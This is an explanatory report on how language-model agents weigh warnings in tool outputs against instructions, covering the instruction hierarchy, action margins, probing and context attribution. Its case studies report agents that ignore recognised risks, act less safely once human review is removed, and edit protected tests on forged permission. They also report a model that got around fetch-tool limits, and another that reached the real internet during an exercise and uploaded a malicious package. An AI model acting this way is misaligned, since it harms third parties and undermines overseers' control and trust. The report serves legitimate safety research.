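# Interpreting how language models weigh contextual evidence against instructions

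## How evidence and instructions meet inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result comes back to the model as more text. People use agents to edit code, search files, send email and manage servers.

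An agent receives instructions from the company that deploys it or the person who uses it. It also receives contextual evidence, from documents and the results of tool calls, about what is true, including whether an instructed action is wise or permitted. The two usually agree. When they conflict, the agent either follows the instruction or changes course, and a file may be permanently lost as a result. Research on how models weigh evidence against instructions is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

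Suppose a user asks an agent that manages a company's file server to delete an old archive. The agent lists the directory and finds a note next to the archive's name that reads "under legal hold, only copy." A legal hold is an order to preserve records that a court case may need, so the note is evidence that the instructed action is dangerous or disallowed. Asking the user before deleting the archive is plainly better than going ahead. It is harder to determine whether a given model will ask, and whether the note is the reason when it does, and stating these questions precisely requires some technical concepts.

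### One stream of tokens

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and feeds them to the model, which produces new tokens. These are either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user, which can be a question.

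Deleting the archive and asking about it are therefore both, for the model, strings of tokens that may come next. The surrounding program removes a file if the model produces the first string and returns control to the user if it produces the second.

Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, a course page on agents, explains that software joins all the messages into a single prompt and that the model has no memory of the conversation beyond it. When a long conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and a warning left out of that version cannot affect what the model does later.

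Role tags separate the company's instructions, the user's request and a directory listing from one another. The tags are special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends, together with a word for its role: system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. For the archive, the stream would open with a system tag and the company's instructions, known as the system prompt. The user's request follows under a user tag, the model's call for a directory listing under an assistant tag, and the listing with its note under a tool tag. The stream ends with another assistant tag, and the model's next tokens go after it.

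Role tags are a slightly loose convention. Different model families use different tokens for them, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, and Codex puts a description of the working directory under the user role, though no user typed it. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* points out that language models process linear sequences of tokens and have no built-in special handling of roles. A tag has an effect only because training taught the model to treat the text after it differently.

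According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs only two layers to look up the role tag in front of a message. But other cues to the role also work well on ordinary training data, and a model may learn those instead. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found signs of this in several models, which internally represented text written in the style of one role as belonging to that role even when it was under another role's tag.

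### Obeying an instruction and updating on evidence

Developers train language models to follow the instruction from the more privileged source when instructions conflict, a rule Wallace and colleagues proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks the sources, from most to least privileged, as system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) leaves out conversation history and puts the developer, the customer who builds an application on the model, between system and user. Models follow the hierarchy imperfectly. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured average compliance of 84.6% when a user's request conflicted with the system prompt and 69.6% when text in a tool output conflicted with the user's task.

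OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, lists tool messages under "No Authority" and treats any instructions inside them as information. This is stricter than ranking tool outputs last, which, read literally, would have a model follow a tool's instructions whenever they didn't conflict with higher-ranked ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also treats instructions in "conversational inputs" as information, a category that includes tool results, documents and search results. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Anthropic's model Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but should not simply carry them out.

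Both rules allow delegation. A user who asks a coding agent to build a feature presumably wants it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe such tool outputs as having implicit authority, as long as following them fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

None of this settles the archive case, because the hierarchy ranks commands and the note in the listing reports a fact. A report can be credible even if its source has no authority, and a source with authority can be mistaken. The user has authority over the archive but may be wrong about it, perhaps never having heard of the hold, and the directory listing may well be right. An agent that obeys an instruction lets its source set the goal, while an agent that updates on evidence revises its estimate of the facts and may then need a different action to reach the same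 goal. The user presumably wanted to free disk space without destroying a court record, so an agent that stops to ask is still serving the user.

OpenAI's document leads to the same result through different clauses. Under it, the assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the user may have made a mistake, the assistant should ask for confirmation before taking any potentially harmful action. The document includes deleting a file among its examples of actions that are hard or impossible to reverse.

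A small calculation shows what ought to matter here. Let q be the probability that the hold is real, L the loss from destroying the archive if it is, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Deleting has an expected cost of qL and asking has a cost of c, so the agent should ask whenever

qL > c

This calculation depends on the reliability of the listing, through q, but not on the rank of the tool role. Anthropic also takes reliability into account, saying that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of a low-quality website. Anybody with write access to the folder could plant a false warning by typing "legal hold" into a file name, and so delay a routine clean-up. But with L very large and c only a moment of the user's time, even a doubtful warning justifies asking the user a question,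 though not much more. If the note contained an instruction to send the archive to an outside address for safekeeping, the agent should treat that instruction as a reason to be suspicious of the note.

A single message can also contain both evidence and instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction as the smallest unit of natural-language command that influences the model, and one message can contain several. A user who writes "delete the old archive, nobody needs it" gives an order and makes a factual claim. Whether a text contains an instruction can also depend on context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email, retrieved by a tool, that carries no directive in one setting but, with the same wording, implies a directive to share project details in another. The legal hold is also hard to classify, since it is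 a report that somebody else, a court or a legal department, has given an order. Because role tags mark whole messages, the model has to work out from the content which parts are commands and which are factual claims.

Training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy may not teach it to use true information from lower roles. In the training tasks that OpenAI describes, a higher-role message sets a constraint, a lower-role message tries to get the model to break it, and the model is rewarded for keeping to it. This is sensible training against malicious text, but it gives the model no practice in letting a true report from a lower role change how it carries out a higher role's request. A model could in principle learn from such tasks to discount all tool text, including warnings, and only tests on warnings can show whether it has.

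### From tokens to a choice

The model first turns every token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. No layer replaces a vector outright. Each one computes something and adds it on, so that every token has a running total that grows from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the numbers that the model computes along the way its activations. For layer l and token position t, the update is roughly

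h(l+1, t) = h(l, t) + attention(l, t) + feedforward(l, t)

where h is the residual stream. The feedforward part works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions, and it consists of many attention heads working side by side. At each position a head scores that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, gathers information in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. One head might connect a pronoun with the name it stands for, while another might look up which word came next the last time the current word appeared.

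In the archive example, the model begins its action at the last position, just after the final assistant tag, while the note about the legal hold is further back, under the tool tag. Only attention heads can carry information from the note to the last position, either directly or through the positions in between. They carry the user's request the same way. Both are added to the same vector, and the standard design has no separate channel for instructions. If a model does keep instructions and facts apart, training produced that separation.

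After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A tool call or a question takes several tokens, so the probability of the whole action is the probability of the first token times that of the second given the first, and so on. These products quickly become tiny, so researchers work with log-probabilities, which turn the products into sums.

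### The action margin, and weight as a change in it

The action margin compares the two things the agent could do:

m(x) = log p(delete | x) − log p(ask | x)

Here x is the entire context, including anything the model has already written before acting. A positive margin means that deletion is more probable than asking. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, a margin of 3 (in natural logarithms) makes deletion about twenty times as probable as asking. When researchers write that a model "prefers" an action, they usually mean only that the action is more probable. Deployed models often pick their tokens at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a negative margin makes deletion less likely than asking but still possible.

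Defining the margin involves several choices. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that prefer actions their instructions forbid, compares each action with several alternatives. It takes the action's score and subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other actions' scores. With only one alternative, this is the simple difference between the two scores. The scores are log-probabilities normalised for length, because a long command would otherwise look improbable just for being long, but the normalisation means that the margin no longer gives true odds. Scoring the option of asking a question is also difficult, because the question can be worded in many ways, each with only a small share of the probability. An experimenter has to fix one wording, add up the probabilities of many, or give the agent a dedicated "ask" tool. A margin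 over a fixed list of candidates also leaves out anything else the model might have done, such as moving the archive to another disk.

With a margin in hand, weight is easy to define. The weight of a piece of context is the change in the action margin when somebody removes or alters that piece. For the note in the listing,

weight(note) = m(x) − m(x without the note)

A negative weight means the note makes the model less likely to delete. The user's request should have a large positive weight on the same scale, so we can directly compare an instruction with a piece of evidence.

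Weight, as defined here, is the measured value, which differs from two other uses of the word. Attention weights are the shares that an attention head assigns to earlier positions, and a head can draw heavily on the note without moving the margin. When Bolin writes that a message's role indicates how much weight its content should have, he is describing the norm, the weight a developer hopes for. Even a large measured weight may not decide the outcome. If the request has pushed the margin high enough, the agent will still delete the archive after the note lowers the margin considerably.

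### Represented, effective, reliable

People who ask whether an agent "noticed" the warning tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether the model represents the warning at all. The standard test is a probe, a simple, usually linear classifier that researchers train to recover some property from activations. If a probe can detect from the activations at the last position whether the archive is under legal hold, then that fact is readable there. Readable means only that a probe can recover the information, which the model itself might not use.

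Whether the warning changes the action is a separate question, and weight measures this effect. Chen and colleagues distinguish what a representation contains from what it controls, and they document models that correctly judge an action to be blocked and still prefer it. This is the judgment–action gap. The opposite mismatch is easy to overlook. An agent that habitually asks before every deletion will ask before deleting the archive, even if the note had no weight. The outcome is safe, but if the note had no weight, it would be wrong to conclude that the agent heeds legal holds. The error might not become apparent until someone turned the habit off.

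Suppose the company wants to let its agent delete files without human review as long as an internal monitor shows no sign of danger. It needs to know how often the monitor misses a real warning, on which models and kinds of task, and whether that rate holds when file names differ from those in the tests or when somebody tries to fool the system. Verification means establishing that a decision is safe, with a stated error rate and under stated conditions, and a reading can be accurate on every example in a paper and still fall well short of that standard.

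Each of the main research methods reveals a different part of this process. Attribution works from outside the model, assigning responsibility for an output to pieces of the context, most directly by removing or rewriting a piece and recomputing the margin. *The Self-Correction Illusion* isolates the influence of a role tag by changing only the tag around a passage and keeping the passage's wording the same. Attribution of this kind measures how much weight the note had in the decision, but doesn't show how the note came to affect it.

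A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, so it can pick up anything that correlates with the property. Ye and colleagues faced this problem when training a probe for roles, because user messages differ from tool outputs in style as well as in tags. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags, so the probe could learn only from the tag. A probe for "legal hold" needs similar care, or it may detect legal vocabulary instead.

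Circuit analysis tries to trace the path from the note to the model's output. A circuit is a small set of attention heads and other components that carry out some behaviour, and a common way to find one is activation patching. The researcher runs the model once with the note and once without it, copies a single component's activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the margin moves towards asking. If it does, that component carries some of the note's influence.

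Steering changes the model's activations directly rather than through the note. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream and measures the change in the margin. Chen and colleagues do this at the last position of the prompt, just before the model commits to an action. A large effect shows that adding the vector can change what the agent does, but steering alone cannot establish whether the model makes a similar change on its own when it reads a real legal hold.

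## What agents do when a warning conflicts with the task

If an agent deletes the archive despite the note about the legal hold, an observer sees only a tool call and a missing file, which fit at least three explanations. The model may have missed the note. It may have noticed the note but discounted it, perhaps because the user seemed to know better. Or it may have recognised the danger, but the recognition didn't affect what it did, which is the judgment–action gap.

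The right fix for the agent depends on which of these happened. A reminder to look for warnings could help a model that misses them, but would do little for one that detects them but treats them as irrelevant. Behavioural experiments vary a model's input and record what it does. They rarely show what caused a particular failure, but any account of the model's internals has to explain their results.

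### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented models with the same dangerous situations in three ways. They used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools, so no real files or bank accounts are at risk. They ran several agents on its 144 cases, kept the runs in which an agent did something risky, and filtered these down to 328. In one example, which is close to the archive case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

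In the knowledge test, a model reads a short summary of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky. In the identification test, it answers the same question about the full record of the run, including all tool calls and their outputs. In the execution test, it gets the record up to just before the risky action and takes over as the agent. The model passes only if a language model grader rates its behaviour completely safe. Tang and colleagues also repeated the execution test with two kinds of help, a safety prompt and a verifier. The table gives pass rates for seven of their nine models.

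| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety prompt | Execution with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7 | 88.4 | 18.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5 | 77.1 | 25.6 | 50.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 81.1 | 9.1 | 53.6 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4 | 99.4 | 60.4 | 18.6 | 49.1 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 82.0 | 8.5 | 26.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 15.6 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
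| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8 | 78.4 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 45.4 |

Models scored far lower on execution than on identification, and the gap was no smaller in the more capable models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had about the same gap as the rest. Still, the design exaggerates the contrast. All 328 situations contain a risk, so a model that answered "yes, risky" every time would score 100% on the first two tests, while passing the execution test requires the grader's top mark. The situations also come from runs in which agents had already gone wrong, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18.3% is weak evidence of how often it acted safely on ordinary tasks.

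The safety prompt adds general guidelines about risk without changing the situation, yet it tripled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate. The verifier is a second copy of the same model that reviews each proposed action. If it flags an action as risky, the agent tries again. Before the review, another step rewrites the record as a general description, because models judge summaries better than full records. With the verifier and this rewriting step, pass rates rose by an average of 55.3 percentage points over the plain agent. Helpfulness scores also rose, so the agents weren't simply refusing to work.

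The models had what they needed to recognise these dangers but by default made little use of it. The identification test includes a direct question about risk, which an agent halfway through a clean-up doesn't get. A model that passes this test and fails the execution test may therefore have noticed the danger and gone ahead, or may never have considered it until asked. These models are also old, released between 2023 and early 2025.

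### Scoring the reasoning apart from the action

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the moment of choice by having each model write a thought and an action at the same decision point. The researchers took 157 recorded agent runs, cut each one off where safety was at stake, and altered one feature at a time to produce 1,249 test items. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The original tool output lists a video editor among the running programs, and the altered version lists a monitor in an intensive care unit. The request stays the same, so a change in behaviour must come from the evidence. This is close to measuring the weight of the evidence, but the researchers count outcomes instead of comparing log-probabilities.

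A panel of three language models graded the thoughts and actions of 20 models, using a four-level scale for thoughts. At the lowest level, the model treats the request as routine. At the second, it mentions the risky element as a plain fact, for example by treating "legal hold" as an ordinary file attribute. At the third, it treats the element as a reason for concern, and at the highest, it spells out what could go wrong.

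Shang and colleagues also separated tasks that have a safe path from tasks that don't. A task has a safe path if at least one action does what the user asked and avoids the danger. "Free up some disk space" has one, because the agent can clear temporary files and leave the archive alone. "Delete the old archive" doesn't, so a safe agent must ask, warn, propose something else or refuse.

Whether an item offered a safe way to complete the task made more difference than almost any other factor measured. Leading models acted unsafely on 5.4–7.4% of items with a safe path and on 26.8–40.0% of items without one. For general-purpose open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the ranges were 12.0–21.5% and 57.9–82.6%. The gap appeared in all 20 models. When models see evidence of danger, they seem to readily change how they carry out an instruction but are much less ready to decline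 it. The leading group included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

When models acted unsafely, their written thoughts usually showed no sign of recognising the risk, and they simply carried out the request. Leading models generally acted more safely when their thoughts treated the risk as a concern. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, acted unsafely about half the time even when its thought spelled out the consequences.

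Models therefore appear to miss dangers more often than they recognise them and carry on, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, a model can register something that it leaves out of its written thought (the faithfulness of written reasoning is covered later in this report). Second, the grading of thoughts is not very reliable. Human annotators agreed only moderately about the level of recognition (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A panel of five models matched the human label on 68.2% of the audited thoughts, compared with 78.6% of the audited judgments about whether an action was safe.

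Some safe behaviour depended on someone being there to check. Shang and colleagues took cases in which a model had acted safely and removed the opportunity for review before the action took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases, compared with 14 of 78 when the action was instead made to affect more people or systems. In one scenario, models that had held back from sending customer data outside the company sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. That scenario adds a permission as well as removing a check, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of oversight. It does suggest that some agents that look careful are in the habit of asking but have no consistent way of responding to the danger when they can't ask.

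### Decisive information that goes unused

When a warning conflicts with the task, an agent that ignores the warning may simply be following its instructions. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer, et al., 2026) rules out that explanation by testing information that helps with the task. The researchers put the complete solution to each task where the agent would come across it. In two sets of programming tasks, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the working directory. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, it was available through a command whose documentation said that it "returns the complete solution to this task."

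The researchers counted a solution as seen if a command brought the file name or the documentation into the agent's context, and as used if any command referred to it.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
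| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the AppWorld documentation in 97.5% of its runs and called the command in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, the share of runs in which this model used a solution it had seen rose from 18% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46% at its highest, but in AppWorld the share stayed near zero at every setting. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to use the solution in every configuration tested, even for a model whose fine-tuning had never included that tool. Agents that did use the solution did so at about the same point with or without the editor, which suggests that the tool suppresses the behaviour rather than just delaying it.

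Engländer and colleagues conjecture that agents with familiar tools fall back on familiar routines. If so, the information enters the context, but the routine has no step that uses it. An agent could overlook a legal hold in the same way if the hold appeared in a directory listing that the agent requested only to find a file's path. Alternatively, a model might notice a file full of answers and leave it alone on principle, because using it looks like cheating. Counting commands can't distinguish deliberate avoidance from inattention. The three models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and fine-tuned versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, all open-weight models from 2025, so the size of the effect in current leading models is an open question.

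### When instructions or factual claims disagree

Agents may mishandle warnings partly because they mishandle conflicts of any kind. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest kind, in which the system prompt and the user give incompatible rules about format, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and put each rule in turn in the system prompt, which is meant to take priority, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

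Six models of the GPT-4o generation followed these rules 74.8–90.8% of the time when each rule appeared alone. When two rules conflicted, the models followed the system prompt's rule only 9.6–45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model. They also tended to follow certain rules regardless of who gave them. In the basic setup, only 0.1–20.3% of responses explicitly acknowledged the conflict, depending on the model. Even in those responses, no model followed the system prompt's rule more than half the time.

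Models treat factual claims differently. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on conflicts between what the model had learned in training, what the user asserted and what a document asserted. Most of the models relied more on the document than on the user, and post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, strengthened this preference. In the archive case, a model with this preference would tend to believe the note over a user's remark that nobody needs the file.

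This somewhat eases the worry that hierarchy training teaches models to discount tool text, but it isn't a direct test. Li and colleagues put both assertions in the user's message, so the document had no tool tag, and the models chose answers to questions rather than actions. The models included Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, older families with many small members. Most of them were also poor at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, and a model that believes documents indiscriminately would heed both real and forged legal holds.

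### Impossible tasks and forged permission

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were each given seven software repairs that they could not complete honestly. Each project contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The system prompt forbade the agent to edit the tests. The first user message explained the contradiction and pointed out that changing the test would make it pass.

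Zhang then varied what else the message contained. In some episodes, it contained nothing more. In others, it reported that another agent had altered the test and had either gone unpunished or had the change blocked and reverted. In the remaining episodes, it included a note, signed "principal," that gave the agent permission to edit the test. The note was not authenticated, and the system prompt still prohibited the edit.

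Forged permission sometimes led models to edit a protected test, but reports of what a peer had gotten away with never did. No model edited a protected test in the 150 valid episodes without the forged permission, while models did so in three of the 52 valid episodes with it. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of these edits, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made the third and undid it on its next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 never edited a protected test.

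The tools mattered too. When GPT-5.6 Sol could change files only by writing out an explicit patch, it seriously considered the forbidden edit in one of seven forged-permission episodes and never made it. With a full command line, it seriously considered the edit in five of seven episodes and made it in two. A command line also gives an agent more power in general, so ease of editing may not fully explain the difference. Each combination of model and condition had only two to seven episodes, so these results are suggestive at best.

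Episodes ended well for different reasons. Claude Fable 5.1 usually reported the problem to a human, reasoning that neither a peer's conduct nor an unverified note could widen its permissions. Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated the extra messages as a trap. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly ignored what peers had done and continued the repair. Checking the test file afterwards would not distinguish these behaviors. The wording of the prompt also affected the outcome. With instructions to stop on finding a flawed test, Claude Fable 5.1 stopped but reported to a human far less often.

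Zhang's models did much better than the older ones, but their task was also easier in one respect, because an explicit prohibition and an opening message that announces the problem are far more conspicuous than three words next to a file name. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases outside such controlled settings in which Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping. For example, it reached data behind a token or a fee and used URL shorteners to get around the limits of its fetch tool.

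### Separating the three explanations from outside

One way to look for the cause of a failure is to read the model's reasoning and find where it went wrong. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* does this for conflicts between instructions. When a response breaks the hierarchy, a grader checks whether the reasoning left out a relevant instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or reached the right conclusion but the response contradicted it. For warnings, the corresponding failures are missing the warning, discounting it, and recognising it but not acting on it.

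All three kinds of failure occurred. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked instructions wrongly when they were close together, but it increasingly left out the earlier one as the researchers inserted more harmless conversation between them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it usually reasoned correctly but still broke the rule. In one safety task, the system prompt forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for the system prompt in pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but included it in the pseudocode. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover every ignored warning, even for one model.

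The same 2026 work reports a gap similar to the one Tang and colleagues found. Gemma-4-31B-IT received a system instruction to answer only in English and later a request for an answer in French. Its compliance fell from 61.7% when one exchange separated the two to zero when eight did, yet it still detected the conflict almost perfectly when asked. As before, detecting a conflict on request doesn't show that the model detected it while composing its answer. The sorting by reasoning is also reliable only to the extent that the reasoning reflects the model's computation, and the researchers treat that reasoning as diagnostic evidence rather than an infallible record.

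Another approach is to strengthen the evidence step by step and see what changes. Anthropic did this in a September 2026 analysis of a serious incident involving Claude Mythos 5. During a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, the model reached the real internet through a configuration error and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Its reasoning repeatedly described everything as a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic restarted the run from various points with the evidence edited.

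Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, which suggests that it recognized the warning without acting on it. When the evidence was unambiguous, the model stopped, which suggests instead that it discounted evidence unless it was very strong. The least plausible explanation is that the model missed the evidence altogether. Other copies of Claude Mythos 5, shown the same tool outputs one at a time without the task history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Something about being deep in the exercise seems to have made the model less likely to interpret them that way.

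In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model correctly identified the company as real in its reasoning but assumed it was a legitimate target. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model significantly less likely to proceed. Its decision depended on whether it thought it had permission, and evidence that the company was real had little effect because the model already accepted this. Outcomes alone would have shown that both models carried out unauthorised attacks, but not that they responded to different evidence.

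Safe outcomes can mislead in the same way. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack immediately after realising that the internet it had reached was real. On its own, that run looks like a model heeding a warning, but when Anthropic's investigators resampled it, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations.

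## Measuring influence by removing or changing parts of the context

Anthropic's investigators studied Claude Mythos 5's attack by editing the evidence in a recorded run and restarting the run. Context attribution turns this kind of experiment into a standard procedure and scores each piece of the context by how much it contributed to the action.

Reading the transcript takes less work but is unreliable. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs, the best language-model judge identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time (Shah, *Causal Agent Replay*, 2026). Counting patterns across many transcripts can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a large collection of attacks on agents in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) and found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived through responses from online services.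 But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way in the first place, so the high share doesn't show that agents trust services too much. After adjusting for the kind of attack, they found no clear difference between services and local sources (odds ratio 1.15, interval 0.63 to 2.02). They argue that anyone who says an agent acted because of something in its history should test the claim by running the same agent from the same state with only that part of the history changed.

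### Deleting, replacing and rerunning

The simplest way to change the context is to delete part of it. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the standard method, called leave-one-out attribution. A researcher splits the context into sources, such as sentences, paragraphs or documents, and computes the probability of the model's recorded response. The researcher then removes one source, recomputes the probability of the same response, and takes the difference in log-probability as that source's score. The researcher repeats this for every source, without having the model generate any new text.

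Measuring the weight of the legal-hold note requires scoring both deleting the archive and asking about it, with and without the note. Most studies score only the action the agent took, which doesn't show whether a piece of context favoured that action over the alternative. For example, a line that supplies the archive's file name would get a high score for the deletion because it makes deleting that file more probable, even though it also makes asking about the file more probable and doesn't favour deletion over asking.

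Leave-one-out needs a separate model evaluation for every piece, which takes a lot of compute when an agent's history runs to many thousands of tokens. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the scores with fewer evaluations. Their method allows each token to be suppressed by any amount between zero and one. If the output changes smoothly enough as tokens are suppressed, a condition they call stability, derivatives in a few random directions are enough to estimate the effect of deleting each token. The number of evaluations grows with √(log(1/ε))/ε, where ε is the acceptable error, and doesn't depend on the length of the context. They also proved that, within their model of computation, no algorithm can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. Their experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on a small retrieval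 task, so it is uncertain whether large agents are stable in this sense. The method estimates leave-one-out scores, so it doesn't help where those scores are misleading.

A common objection to deletion is that it produces contexts the model would never normally see. Cutting the note shortens the listing and might leave the archive as the only entry without a comment, and the model could react to that oddity. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list a placebo, inert text of the same length, among the possible edits. In the listing, "last opened in March" could replace "under legal hold, only copy". No replacement is perfectly neutral, however, and "copied to backup" would encourage deletion. Trying several replacements is a sensible precaution. If the note's score varies widely between them, the experiment is partly measuring the replacements.

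Researchers can also keep the wording and change only the role tag. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp) reports that models explicitly corrected wrong claims 23–93 percentage points more often when the same words appeared under a user, tool or memory tag instead of in the model's own reasoning. A text's influence score therefore depends on where the text appears. The legal-hold note, for example, could have quite different weights in a directory listing and in the user's message.

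To find out what an agent would have done with an edited context, the researcher has to restart it with that context and let it act. Rescoring a fixed action doesn't show this. Agents choose partly at random, so Shah reruns each case many times and compares the distributions of outcomes. But resampling an early, irrelevant step also resamples every later step, including the one that mattered, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling the agent's choice still clearly changes the outcome. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping everything before a decision fixed, changing only what the model can see, and comparing that one decision.

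*CausalFlow* (2026) uses reruns to look for repairs. A language model proposes several corrected versions of a step, the agent continues from each one, and the step counts as responsible for the failure if any version leads to success. This is useful for debugging, but a step where a repair works is not necessarily where the run went wrong. A reasonable step could count as responsible because an unusually clever replacement made the run succeed.

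Reruns also depend on restoring the agent's environment. If a researcher removes the note from the listing but leaves the hold in the file system, the agent may list the directory again and find it. Even an apparently exact copy can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored them from byte-identical snapshots. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a tool failure rate of 5%, and in 20 at a rate of 20%, because the snapshot omitted the position of the random-number generator. Saving that position removed every divergence. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the problem. The experiment used a fixed script in place of the model, so the effect on real agents is unknown.

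Gradient scores require no edits to the context. One backward pass through the network computes how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each token's vector. This is fast, but it requires access to the model's weights, and the response to a tiny change may not predict the effect of removing the token. Liaw and colleagues point out that such local approximations can underestimate the effect of a deletion. Attention scores also take little extra computation because the model already produces them, but they are a poor guide to how much weight the model gives each token unless researchers first establish which attention heads matter for the decision.

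### Why a single weight can mislead

Researchers usually report the results of all these methods as one number per piece of context, which may not be enough. Suppose a researcher removes the user's instruction, the warning, or both, and measures the margin between deleting the archive and asking about it. The margins below are invented for illustration, and the percentages assume that deleting and asking are the only options.

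| What the context contains | Action margin | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor warning | −1 | 27% |
| Instruction only | 3 | 95% |
| Warning only | −3 | 5% |
| Both | 2.5 | 92% |

Without an instruction, the warning lowers the margin from −1 to −3, so its weight is −2. With the instruction, the warning lowers the margin from 3 to 2.5, so its weight is only −0.5. This reduces the chance of deletion from about 95% to 92%, so an agent that always picks the more probable action deletes the archive with or without the warning.

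Leave-one-out starts from the full context and so gives the warning a score of −0.5. This correctly measures how much the warning changed this particular decision, but it does not show that legal holds generally have little influence on the model. The same warning has four times the weight when nobody has asked for the deletion.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, takes both situations into account. It adds the pieces to an empty context in every possible order and averages what each piece contributes when it arrives. With two pieces there are only two orders:

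Shapley(warning) = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−0.5) = −1.25

Shapley(instruction) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 5.5 = 4.75

Adding the instruction first raises the margin by 4, from −1 to 3, and adding it second raises it by 5.5, from −3 to 2.5. The two Shapley values add up to 3.5, the difference between having both pieces and having neither. Leave-one-out scores don't always add up to that difference, and here they are 5.5 and −0.5, which add up to 5.

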